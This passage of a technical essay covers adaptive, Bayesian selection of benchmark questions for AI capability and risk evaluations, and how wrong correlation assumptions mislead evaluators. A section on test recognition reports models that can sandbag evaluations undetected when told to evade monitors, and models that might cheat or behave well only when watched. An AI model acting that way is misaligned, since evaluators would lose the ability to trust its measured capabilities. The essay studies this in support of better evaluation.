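HiBayES analyses results an evaluator already has. Several newer systems use earlier models' scores, or the new model's own answers, to choose which benchmark question to run next, much as a knowledge-gradient policy would. Most of their data are passes and failures, which fit the normal model less well than the scores in the risk example.

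### Pass rates and their noise

If a model passes each question with probability p, its pass rate over n questions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. With 100 questions and p = 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and halving it takes 400 questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) estimated scores on 19 benchmarks from random samples. The average error was 4.8 points with 50 questions and 2.1 with 200.

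The evaluator doesn't know p, and using the observed pass rate instead works badly near 0 and 1. Suppose a model fails all 20 tasks in a cyber test. The estimated pass rate and its standard error are both 0, as if the result were certain. But a model with a true pass rate of 5% would fail all 20 tasks 36% of the time, and one with a pass rate of 14% would do so about 5% of the time. If the model passes two of the 20, the usual 95% interval runs from −3% to 23%. Safety evaluators often work in this range, because a new dangerous ability may first appear as a few successes among many failures.

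Item response theory, which comes from research on human exams, replaces the pass rate with an ability that can take any value. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, a model with ability θ passes a question of difficulty b with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

This probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 95% when it is three units higher. A common extension multiplies θ − b by the question's discrimination, a, which measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones.

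Each question then contributes a²p(1 − p) of Fisher information about the model's ability, and the standard error is one over the square root of the total. With a = 1, a hundred questions give a standard error of 0.2 if it passes half of them, but 1.0 if it passes 99%.

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, apply the Rasch model to four kinds of behaviour, including refusing harmful requests and resisting pressure to agree with the user. They run each question 40 times on nine reference models and keep those that at least one model passes between 20% and 80% of the time. If a new model is too strong or too weak for these questions, a search generates new ones that the model passes about half the time. They treat each kind of behaviour as a separate problem, so a result on refusals doesn't change the estimates for the other three.

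### Matching questions to ability

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues also choose questions this way in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). They fitted the difficulty and discrimination of each question to results from 102 models. After each answer from a new model, they re-estimate its ability and run the question with the most Fisher information at that estimate. A correct answer usually leads to a harder question.

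Here, a result changes the predictions for other questions only through the estimated ability, much like a factor belief with a single factor and no question-specific part. Hofmann and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately, because models that covered several abilities or all the benchmarks at once did worse. A result on one benchmark therefore doesn't change the predictions for another.

The method was tested on six benchmarks, using saved versions of six models from different points in their training. The table separates the effect of estimating ability from the effect of choosing questions. Rank error measures how badly the result on one benchmark predicts a model's rank on another benchmark for the same ability. Fluctuation measures how much results change between successive versions of a model. Lower values are better for both measures.

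| Measure | Questions | Random questions, plain accuracy | Random questions, estimated ability | Chosen questions, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, choosing them hardly improved the ranking but still halved the fluctuation. It also avoided questions with wrong answer keys, which tend to have low discrimination. On MMLU, a random set of 100 questions contained an average of 0.75 such questions, compared with 0.01 for a chosen set.

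The method has trouble with models much stronger than the 102 it learned from. Questions that none of those models solved all get the same maximum difficulty. A stronger model quickly reaches these questions, and the method can't rank them by difficulty.

### Running the same prompt again

A language model can give different responses to the same prompt. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, estimate a pass probability for each prompt and choose which prompt to run again. They mainly aim to count the prompts whose pass probability is above a threshold, such as the harmful requests that a model refuses at least 95% of the time.

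The belief about each prompt's pass rate is a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1. Each pass adds 1 to one of its two parameters, and each failure adds 1 to the other. The next run goes to the prompt expected to reduce the variance of the count most. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the prior is uniform. For a prompt with no runs, one run reduces the variance by 0.0625 on average. For a prompt that has passed nine times out of ten, the reduction is only about 0.00004, because its pass rate is almost certainly above the threshold.

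An agent passed 17 of 27 GAIA questions in a single run, but after repeated runs, the most likely number of questions with a pass probability above 90% was six. Compared with running every prompt equally often, the method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs on GAIA and another agent benchmark, and over 50% fewer on a set of chat comparisons.

The method saved no runs on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, when the threshold was 95%. The model refused most of these requests nearly every time, but confirming a rate that high takes many runs. With a uniform prior, it takes 44 refusals in a row to be 90% sure that the refusal rate is above 95%. Ten are enough for a threshold of 80%. At thresholds of 80% or lower, the method saved 54% to 84% of the runs.

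The beliefs about different prompts are independent, so hundreds of runs on similar prompts don't change the belief about a new one. Kher and colleagues suggest a hierarchical model as one way to share information between prompts.

### Earlier models' scores as the prior

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shares information between questions by using earlier models' results on the same benchmark. Each question's average result becomes its prior mean, and the covariances between questions across those models become the prior covariances. ProEval then picks the next question that most reduces the variance of the average score. Because the beliefs are normally distributed, the evaluator can work out the whole sequence in advance and run the questions in parallel.

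Huang and colleagues estimated the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine benchmarks, using 1% of the questions in each. Four of the benchmarks compare the model's safety judgements with people's. Adding the prior to a plain random sample cut the average error across the nine benchmarks from 6.7 points to 2.7, and choosing the questions instead of sampling them randomly cut it further to 1.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from the prior, at least for this model.

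ProEval also reports needing 8 to 65 times fewer questions than other methods to get within 1 point of the true score. It often needs only one or two. One or two answers can't reveal much about a new model, so the prior must already have been close to the true score.

The same beliefs can guide a search for failures. ProEval selects the questions that the model will probably fail, then runs those with the most uncertain outcomes. On StrategyQA, a reasoning benchmark, the model failed 48% of the questions found this way, compared with 17% of random questions.

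With 15 earlier models, ProEval's prior has at most 14 factors and no question-specific part. Because the prior also depends on the earlier models being similar to the new one, ProEval is designed to use only similar models, and it gives no estimate if there are fewer than three.

### BayesAME

In *BayesAME*, published in July 2026, Paula Cordero Encinar and colleagues start from similar beliefs but take more care when earlier results can't tell questions apart. Like ProEval, the method comes from Google DeepMind. It works as follows:

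1. Put two questions in the same group if every reference model got the same score on both.
2. Give the new model an unknown ability for each group. The prior mean is the reference models' average score on that group. The covariance between two groups comes from a kernel, α exp(−βd), where d is the average squared difference between the reference models' scores on them.
3. Run a question. Its score equals the group's ability plus a normal error, whose variance is proportional to the number of questions in the group.
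4. Update the beliefs about all the groups, and estimate the overall score from the actual results and the predictions for the remaining questions.
5. Choose the question with the largest information gain about the overall score, and repeat until the estimate is precise enough.

For pass/fail scores, d is the share of reference models that passed one group and failed the other. With β at its starting value of 1, two groups have a correlation of 0.90 if a tenth of the reference models passed only one of them, and 0.37 if all the models did. The method re-estimates α and β after every 50 questions.

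The larger error for larger groups is a precaution, like the group uncertainty in HSPR, in case the new model passes one question in a group and fails another.

The information gain has a closed form:

information gain = −½ log(1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the question's score and the overall score, given the results so far. A question with ρ = 0.6 has an information gain of 0.22 nats and removes 36% of the overall score's variance. When there is only one quantity to estimate, information gain and variance reduction always select the same question.

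If a benchmark has N questions and fewer than N − 10 groups, BayesAME chooses questions at random. Cordero Encinar and colleagues found that choosing by information gain biased the estimates when one group was much larger than the others. With random choice, the method also estimates the overall score differently, by taking the average result so far and correcting for having run too many or too few questions from each group.

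Testing stops once the estimate is stable and the 95% interval for the overall score is narrow enough. In the trials, the estimate had to stay within a range of 0.5 points over the last 30 questions, and the interval had to be narrower than a chosen width of between 0.5 and 3 points. A random sample from a very large benchmark would need about 4,300 questions to reach a width of 3 points at a pass rate of 50%. BayesAME can need far fewer because it uses the prior and because a benchmark is finite, so the overall score is known exactly after the last question.

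An extension tests several new models together. It treats their abilities as different mixtures of the same hidden components, so one model's result also changes the estimates for the others. All the models first answer a random 10% of the questions, which shows how similar they are. The method then chooses the most informative question for each model in turn. With ten highly correlated models, this reached the same accuracy with fewer questions than testing them separately, but it did slightly worse with ten models picked at random. A developer comparing several versions of one model would be more likely to benefit.

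Cordero Encinar and colleagues also tested a non-myopic method, which searched for the best set of two or five questions, ran one question from the set, and searched again. It was about as accurate as choosing one question at a time. This result supports one-step rules for estimating an average, but not necessarily for threshold decisions, where two tests can be worth far more together than separately.

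A version that kept all scores between 0 and 1 was slower and less accurate, because it needed approximations. Huang and colleagues similarly found that a method designed for pass/fail data had an error of 16.5 points on StrategyQA, compared with 6.2 for a plain random sample. The normal model probably does well because these systems estimate averages over many questions, which are roughly normally distributed even when single results are not, but an evaluator with one success in 20 dangerous tasks can't rely on this.

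### Does choosing questions beat choosing at random?

Zhang and colleagues doubt that careful selection helps much. They compared 11 ways of estimating a benchmark score from a few questions fixed in advance. In one set of trials, the new models were similar to the earlier ones. In the other, the earlier models were the weaker half and the new models were the top 30%. The table shows the average error of some methods in percentage points.

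| Method | Questions | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 50 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample and regression | 50 | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples and regression | 50 | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Clustered questions and item response theory | 50 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample and corrected predictions | 50 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Average of a random sample | 100 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

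The regression learns from earlier models how answers on the sample relate to the full score. It did best for models similar to those earlier ones, and searching 10,000 samples for a good one barely improved it. For stronger models, its error was nearly three times that of a plain average.

The method with corrected predictions was more robust. It predicts the new model's result on every question, measures the average prediction error on the questions it has run, and corrects the overall estimate by that amount. The correction works even when the predictions are poor, but only because the questions it has run are a random sample, so an evaluator who chooses questions for how informative they are can't rely on it.

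Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beats a random sample twice the size. Their averages support this for stronger models but not for similar models, where the regression with 50 questions had a smaller error than a random sample of 100.

Cordero Encinar and colleagues replied with trials on seven benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, ARC-Challenge, MuSR, IFEval and Natural QA Openbook. They tested ten new models at a time, chosen either at random or as the ten strongest. When they tested the ten strongest, they left out the next-strongest 20% of models to create a gap. Some trials used the probability that a model gave to the right answer instead of a pass or fail. The next table shows selected results with half of the available reference models. The error measure covers every sample size up to the whole benchmark and gives more weight to larger samples.

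| Benchmark and type of score | New models | BayesAME | Same beliefs, random questions | Average of a random sample | ProEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pass/fail | Similar | 61.5 | 66.4 | 76.5 | 96.3 |
| GPQA, pass/fail | Stronger | 68.9 | 72.7 | 81.7 | 418.1 |
| IFEval, pass/fail | Similar | 49.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 | 78.5 |
| IFEval, pass/fail | Stronger | 58.1 | 58.1 | 64.5 | 1,017.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, probability | Similar | 13.1 | 17.1 | 27.8 | 82.6 |
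| MMLU-Pro, probability | Stronger | 26.8 | 31.1 | 40.8 | 570.8 |

Across the 12 pass/fail comparisons, applying BayesAME's beliefs to a random sample of questions reduced the error by 22% on average. In five of the 12, the method also chose the questions, which reduced the error by a further 9%. In the other seven, it fell back on random choice. With probabilities instead of pass/fail results, the reductions were 33% and 14%, and the method fell back on random choice in only one of 12 comparisons.

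Cordero Encinar and colleagues say their results overturn the earlier doubts, and they do show that choosing questions can help, even for stronger models, if earlier results distinguish the questions well enough. But having good beliefs helped more than choosing questions well. The results with probabilities also concern an easier quantity, the average probability of the right answer, which even a plain random sample estimates with less error. An agent that either breaks into a server or fails provides no such probability. Choosing tasks well mattered more for the software agents in HSPR, where picking tasks at random nearly doubled the error.

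The comparison puts ProEval at somewhat of a disadvantage because Cordero Encinar and colleagues turned off the rule that lets it withhold an estimate. The error measure also gives the most weight to large samples, where ProEval still uses its own predictions for questions it has already run.

Adaptive testing also has practical drawbacks. Ling and colleagues point out that testing takes longer when each question can't be chosen until the previous one is answered, and that models which answered different questions are harder to compare. They advise evaluators to record every question each model received.

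### Estimating a score or making a decision

The four main systems share information and respond to results in different ways, but all are designed to estimate something about the model.

| System | Does one result change beliefs about other questions? | Do results affect the choice of the next question? | What it tries to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kher and colleagues | No | Yes | Number of prompts above a threshold |
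| Hofmann and colleagues | Yes, through one ability | Yes | Ability |
| ProEval | Yes | No | Average score |
| BayesAME | Yes | Only when it re-estimates the prior | Overall score |

None of them values a result by how much it would improve a safety decision. Kher and colleagues come closest, since a threshold could represent an acceptable refusal rate. But they count every prompt equally and don't distinguish wrongly trusting a model from wrongly restricting it.

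This affects when to stop testing. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model can pass more than 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. If the estimate is 20%, a margin of 10 points either way is precise enough to decide, but BayesAME with a target width of 3 points would keep testing until the margin was 1.5 points. If the estimate is 49.5%, BayesAME could stop at that margin even though the true pass rate might be on either side of 50%.

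It also affects which test to run. In the example with three risk questions, an evaluator who wants to know the model's average capability would start with the cyber test, whose information gain is 0.19 nats, compared with 0.09 for the biology test. This order stays the same when the AI research decision is nearly settled, although the biology test is then worth more to the developer.

Most methods in the wider literature have the same aim as these systems. In their survey, Ling and colleagues define the goal as matching the score or ranking from a full evaluation at a lower cost. Some of the methods they cover end in a decision, such as declaring one model the winner, promoting a model or sending an uncertain case to a more expensive judge. Choosing safeguards would also require a penalty for each kind of mistake.

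An evaluator could keep BayesAME's beliefs and change only the rule for choosing questions. The means and covariances of those beliefs are enough to calculate the predictive shift in the pass rate for each set of dangerous tasks. With a threshold and a penalty for each set, the evaluator can then use the formula for separate decisions to calculate the value of running any question next.

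## What goes wrong when the assumed correlations are wrong

All these calculations take the covariance matrix as given. If the matrix is wrong, the evaluator may choose the wrong tests. Worse, she may become confident in a mistaken estimate for a question that nobody tested.

### A correlation that does not exist

Suppose the evaluator assumes a correlation of 0.8 between cyber offence (Q1) and AI research (Q2), each with a variance of 1, and then measures Q1 exactly. She estimates Q2 as 0.8θ₁ and believes her error has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. But if the two capabilities are unrelated, her error, θ₂ − 0.8θ₁, has a variance of 1 + 0.64 = 1.64. Ignoring the cyber result would have left a variance of only 1.

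For an assumed correlation a and a true correlation ρ, the real error variance is 1 + a² − 2aρ.

| Assumed correlation | Error variance the evaluator expects | Real variance if the truth is 0.8 | If the truth is 0.4 | If the truth is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Inferring Q2 from Q1 does harm whenever the true correlation is less than half the assumed one, whether or not the cyber test is noisy. Wrongly assuming no correlation is a milder mistake, because the evaluator wastes information but is still right about how uncertain she is on each question.

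The policy also tends to keep a false correlation from being discovered. Suppose the exact cyber result is −1. The estimate for AI research falls to −0.8, and the evaluator calculates only a 9% chance that the model is over the AI research threshold. An AI research test with a noise of 1 now seems worth only 0.0005, so the policy will choose almost any biology test first. If the capabilities are actually unrelated, the chance is still 50% and the test is worth 0.282. Only AI research tests could expose the mistake, and the policy doesn't run them because of it. The falling variances don't reveal the mistake either, because they don't depend on the scores.

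### An error that every test shares

Now suppose the correlations between capabilities are right, but every test returns

θₓ + b + noise,

where b is the same for all tests. It could come from poor prompts, a lenient grader or a model that holds back. Let θₓ have a variance of 1 and b a variance of 0.5.

Repeating the test averages out the noise and eventually reveals the sum θₓ + b, but not how much of it is θₓ. The variance of θₓ never falls below 1 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or 1/3, however many tests the evaluator runs. An evaluator whose model leaves out b would attribute the whole score to capability. The variance she reports would approach zero, but her error would approach b, which has a variance of 0.5.

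Testing other questions helps somewhat. If n capabilities are unrelated and the evaluator tests each one endlessly, the remaining variance is 1/(n + 2), which is 0.2 for three questions and 0.08 for ten. Ten unrelated capabilities are unlikely to all be low, so low scores on all ten suggest a shared error. But if half of each capability's variance comes from a general component, the remaining variance never falls below 0.25, because a model that is weak at everything gets much the same scores as a model whose tests all score too low.

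A direct check on b avoids this problem. If three questions share that general component and all have been tested endlessly, the variance left in b is 0.29, and each capability equals its known sum minus b. An exact check on b would therefore settle all three questions. If it showed that the test results were 0.3 too low, all three estimates would rise by 0.3. With the estimates at their thresholds and three separate decisions, the check is worth 0.64, while another ordinary test is worth nothing. Even a check with a noise variance of 0.5 would reduce the variance of every question to 0.18.

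The evaluator can easily include this in the model by adding b as one more unknown and treating each test as measuring a sum. The check has no value on its own, like the calibration tasks for the new software tools, so she should list it and a capability test as one combined test.

Developers already correct for some shared errors. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests can score too low on tests of dangerous knowledge. OpenAI, quoted in a LessWrong review titled *GPT-6 Astra*, identifies refusals and counts them as successes to get an upper bound on performance. Leaked test questions make scores too high. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better on that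 version than its predecessor.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment. The evaluators were largely models from the same family as the one under test, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, many evaluations could share the same error. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a test transcript as more test-like than a real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. These scores measure what models can do when asked, not whether they think about being tested during ordinary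 evaluations or act on it.

The direction of the error is also uncertain. Li and colleagues note that a model might deliberately underperform on a capability test, or might cheat because it knows the task is a test. On a behavioural test, it might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because a simulation has no real consequences.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on the assumed correlation between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use. In its example, a coding assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and a misaligned one would write insecure code in 1% of tasks. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But this calculation assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests and in use. If we allow a 10% chance that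 a misaligned assistant would recognise every test and behave well, the odds level off at about 1 to 10, however many more tests of the same kind it passes.

Developers' reports give reasons to take the problem seriously, though the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra found that the model, when told to evade its monitors, could underperform on evaluations without its monitors detecting it. This is evidence that the model can do so, but not that it tends to do so without instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and advises readers to weigh its alignment results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being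 tested so often that the results would be unreliable.

Anthropic has tried something close to a direct check on b. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, but had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic adds that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same caution would appear in real use. The check also requires access to the model's internals, which many outside evaluators lack.

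Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor substitute. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which such remarks had little effect on behaviour, and other research in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. Measures can also disagree. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, reports that the model mentioned tests more often than recent models had, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. An evaluator therefore has good reason to give b a variance above zero, but little basis for choosing how large it should be.

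### A model that breaks the pattern

The correlations may also hold for every earlier model but not for the next one. More data on earlier models would correct a chance correlation, but it won't help if a developer has changed how it trains its models.

Behaviour can change quickly from one model to the next. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An evaluator who expected Astra to behave like Sol would have been badly wrong. The change was an improvement, although a model might also score well because it recognised the test.

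Tools for measuring one model can also fail on another. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they brought out one model's ability to recognise tests could work little better than chance on another model, so they choose questions separately for each model.

An extreme score can be a sign that the old pattern no longer holds. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the new model follows the old pattern, with a correlation of 0.8 between cyber offence and AI research and a standard deviation of 1 for cyber offence. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that its developer trained it specially for cyber tasks, in which case the standard deviation for cyber offence is 2 and the cyber result gives no information about AI research.

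| Exact cyber result | Chance that the pattern has broken | AI research estimate | Estimate if the pattern were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 15% | 0.68 | 0.8 |
| +3 | 79% | 0.52 | 2.4 |

The higher cyber result leads to a lower estimate for AI research, because specialised training better explains that result. A single normal belief can't represent this, since its estimates always move in proportion to the surprise.

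A normal belief with fixed covariances also cannot become less certain after a result, although real evaluators sometimes should. For example, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Learning the correlations while testing

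One remedy is to treat the covariance matrix as unknown too. Qu, Ryzhov and Fu (2012), in *Ranking and Selection with Unknown Correlation Structures*, developed the first practical method for doing this while testing one option at a time. They start with an inverse-Wishart distribution, a standard probability distribution over covariance matrices, with a central matrix and a number that sets how strongly to believe in that matrix.

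If every round tested all K options, the updated belief would keep the same form and a simple formula would give it. Testing just one option changes the form, so Qu and colleagues replace the updated belief with the closest one that has the original form. With this replacement, one test adds about 1/K as much confidence as a full round. They then calculate the knowledge gradient with the usual sorted lines, except that Z follows a Student's t-distribution, which makes large surprises more likely. For the same estimated means and covariances, a test is worth more when the correlations are unknown. The computing time grows with the number of options at the same rate as before.

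Qu (2014), in *Simulation Optimization*, tested the method on choosing the windiest of 64 sites for a wind farm. He used 1,800 days of weather data to set the true values in each of four states, and deliberately chose starting beliefs that favored the wrong site. Each policy had 200 measurements. He also tested two smaller problems, finding the slowest of 20 queues and allocating staff in a service network. The table shows the average loss, or how far the chosen option fell short of the best one.

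| Problem | Knowledge gradient, learned correlations | Knowledge gradient, fixed correlations | Most uncertain option, learned correlations | Current favourite, learned correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, Kansas | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.054 | 0.307 |
| Wind, Washington | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.265 |
| Wind, Iowa | 0.051 | 0.089 | 0.123 | 0.192 |
| Wind, Oklahoma | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.182 | 0.241 |
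| Queues | 0.318 | 0.468 | 0.486 | 0.698 |
| Network | 0.194 | 0.290 | 0.342 | 0.334 |

Learning the correlations reduced the knowledge gradient's loss by 30% to 75%. A policy that learned them but always tested the option that looked best so far still did worse on all six problems than the knowledge gradient with fixed correlations. *Sequential Selection with Unknown Correlation Structures*, the 2015 journal version of this work, also reports better results than existing methods for known correlations.

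In the 2012 trials, the knowledge gradient with fixed correlations got sharply worse over its first few measurements. For a while it chose worse sites than it would have chosen from the starting beliefs alone. Qu and colleagues suspect that false correlations caused it to use new results wrongly, which is the failure described above for Q1 and Q2. When they averaged over many starting beliefs instead of using one misleading set, their own policy still performed best, but the early decline was worse for all the policies.

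A poor starting matrix can still worsen results after many measurements, even when the method can learn. Zhang and Song (2016), in *Moment Matching Based Conjugacy Approximation for Bayesian Ranking and Selection*, compared ways of updating the belief in a problem with nine options. With moderate correlations, the method of Qu and colleagues had a loss of 0.129 after 1,000 measurements when its starting belief was based on five samples of every option, and 0.056 when it was based on 25. The same increase in starting samples reduced the loss for one of Zhang and Song's own updates from 0.165 to 0.005.

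The method suits AI evaluations less well than it suits wind farms. *Bayesian Covariance Uncertainty for Adaptive Pilot-Sampling Termination in Multi-fidelity Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that a single parameter of the inverse-Wishart sets the confidence in every covariance. So the inverse-Wishart can't represent the beliefs of an evaluator who is fairly sure how cyber offence relates to AI research but very unsure how it relates to biology. The method also uses one matrix for both the true values and the measurement errors, so it can't distinguish related capabilities from shared measurement error. Finally, testing one new model gives at most one pair of true values for cyber offence and AI research, which is far too little to establish a correlation.

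A simpler version keeps two candidate matrices and gives each a probability. In the earlier example, an AI research test seemed to be worth 0.0005 after an exact cyber result of −1. If the evaluator allows a 5% chance that the correlation is 0 instead of 0.8, the test is worth 0.0065, and with a 20% chance it is worth 0.035. Modest doubts can therefore bring a neglected question back into consideration. But she has to choose these probabilities herself, and because the exact formula no longer applies, she has to estimate the values numerically.

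### Simpler protections

The easiest protection is probably to move variance from the shared components to the question-specific ones. In the first table, halving the assumed correlation from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the error variance from 0.36 to 0.52 if the true correlation is 0.8, but lowers it from 1.64 to 1.16 if the true correlation is 0. After the cyber result of −1, the AI research test would be worth 0.097, so the evaluator would probably run it. The drawback is that she may not need this extra test. With three separate decisions, the cyber test would still come first, with a value of 0.395 against 0.368 for biology.

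She can also begin with one randomly chosen question in each domain before following the policy. This gives some direct evidence in every domain, and the random choice makes the average prediction error a fair estimate of the error on the other questions. In the example with three risk questions, this requires no extra tests, because the policy would choose AI research next anyway after scores of +1 on the cyber and biology tests. But with ten domains and a budget of twelve tests, it would leave only two for the policy to allocate.

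For a question where a mistake would be very serious, the evaluator can require a minimum number of direct tests whatever the policy recommends. But a direct test does little good if she interprets it using the same false correlation. After the cyber result of −1, she believes the AI research estimate of −0.8 so firmly that a direct score would have to exceed 2.2 to bring it over the threshold. If the capabilities are unrelated, that happens only 6% of the time, and the test's gain is 0.08 instead of 0.28. She should therefore also report the estimate from the direct tests alone. If the correlation was right, she has spent money on those tests that she could have used for something else.

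Direct tests also let her check her predictions. Under the false correlation, she expects the AI research score to have a variance of 1.36, but its real variance is 2.64. The score will be more than two expected standard deviations from her prediction about 15% of the time, compared with 5% if her beliefs were right, so one surprise is only weak evidence that they are wrong. With ten independent predictions that all understate the variance this much, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the problem only about half the time. Even a long series of accurate predictions wouldn't rule out a shared error, because an error that lowers every score doesn't make one score a worse predictor of another.

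### Reporting results from tests chosen along the way

Choosing tests in response to earlier results creates another bias if the evaluator reports plain averages. Suppose a capability is exactly at its threshold of 0 and each test has noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the first score is below 0, the evaluator stops testing and reports that score. Otherwise, the evaluator tests again and reports the average of the two. The second test tends to bring down a high first score, but low first scores are never retested, so the reported result is 0.2 too low in expectation. This makes the model look safer than it is.

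If the prior and the noise model are right, Bayesian estimates already allow for luck in the first score, so they don't need a correction for it. This no longer holds when the assumed correlations are wrong.

Selecting the best of several results biases the estimate in the other direction, an effect often called the winner's curse. An evaluator may try ten sets of prompts to bring out a model's full ability and report the highest score. If all ten are equally good and each score has an independent error of 5 points, the highest will be nearly 8 points too high on average.

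*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that reporting the winner's score after a prompt search could be too optimistic and could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped, in experiments with 11 open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The paper's method stops the search, fixes a shortlist and takes a separate set of tasks. It repeatedly splits those tasks in two, uses one part to decide how much weight each set of prompts should get, and measures performance on the other. This requires tasks the search hasn't used, which are hard to spare when a dangerous-capability test has only 20. The study doesn't cover a policy that chooses between different risk questions, but an evaluator can apply the same principle by keeping some direct tasks out of the adaptive process and using them only to check the final estimates.

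## Applying the method to AI risk evaluations before a release

With those protections in place, an evaluator can plan tests of a real model. Most of the effort comes before the first test, because the evaluator has to write down judgements that people usually leave unstated.

1. List the decisions that the results will inform, who makes each one, and the capability level at which it changes. If several questions inform one decision, count that decision once.
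2. Give each decision a loss weight, which is the cost of being wrong about a model one unit from the threshold.
3. State a mean and a variance for each question and the correlations between them, given what is already known about this model. Allow for question-specific variance and for errors that tests share.
4. List the available tests with their noise and price. If two tests are useful only together, list the pair as one test.
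5. Calculate the value of each test, using the sum formula for separate decisions or simulation for a single release decision.
6. Run the best test, update all the means and covariances, and check the score against the prediction.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until no test is worth its price and any required direct tests are complete. Then make the decisions.

### A worked sequence with prices

Prices have to be in the same units as losses. If the developer thinks that leaving out safeguards for a model one unit over a threshold would do $1 million of damage, a cyber test that costs $270,000 has a price of 0.27 units. In this example, the AI research test costs a third as much, 0.09 units, and the biology test costs 0.05. Everything else is as before, with three separate decisions and a correlation of 0.8 between cyber offence and AI research.

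| Test | Price | Value at the start | Value after AI research scores +1 | Value after biology also scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 0.27 | 0.508 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| AI research | 0.09 | 0.508 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Biology | 0.05 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.023 |

The evaluator runs the AI research test first because it is worth as much as the cyber test and costs less. After a score of +1, only the biology test is worth its cost. After that test gives a score of −1, every remaining test costs more than it is worth, so the evaluator stops. The developer adds safeguards for cyber offence and AI research but not for biology.

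Because the knowledge gradient can undervalue tests that are more useful in combination, the evaluator should check the decision to stop. An easy way is to calculate the value of perfect knowledge, which no set of tests can exceed. Perfect knowledge of both cyber offence and AI research would now be worth 0.267, slightly less than the cost of one cyber test. Unlimited AI research tests would be worth just under 0.18, the cost of two. Perfect knowledge of biology would be worth 0.098, and two biology tests cost 0.10. Stopping is therefore the right decision if the evaluator's beliefs are accurate.

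The developer has added cyber safeguards without anyone running a cyber test. If the two capabilities are actually unrelated, a cyber test would still be worth 0.282 to someone who knew that, slightly more than its cost of 0.27. Under the evaluator's own beliefs, the test is worth only 0.074. If she insists on one direct cyber test anyway, she gives up about 0.20 by her own estimate to protect against a wrong correlation.

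### When a cheap test of another question should come first

The AI research test can be the better first choice even for an evaluator who worries mainly about cyberattacks. Suppose the evaluator gives mistakes about cyber offence a weight of 1 and mistakes about AI research a weight of 0.25, and ignores biology. The cyber test is then worth 0.339 and the AI research test 0.296. But the cyber test costs more, so its net value is only 0.07, compared with 0.21 for the AI research test.

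For the price of one cyber test, she could also run the AI research test three times, which would be worth 0.363 in total, again more than the cyber test. The advantage is much smaller than you would expect from the price difference, because repeated tests of one question have diminishing returns. If she cared only about cyber offence, the three tests would be worth 0.276, slightly less than the single cyber test at 0.282.

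All of this depends on the correlation. If it is really zero, the AI research test is worth only 0.07 to this evaluator, less than it costs.

### Net value or value per unit of cost

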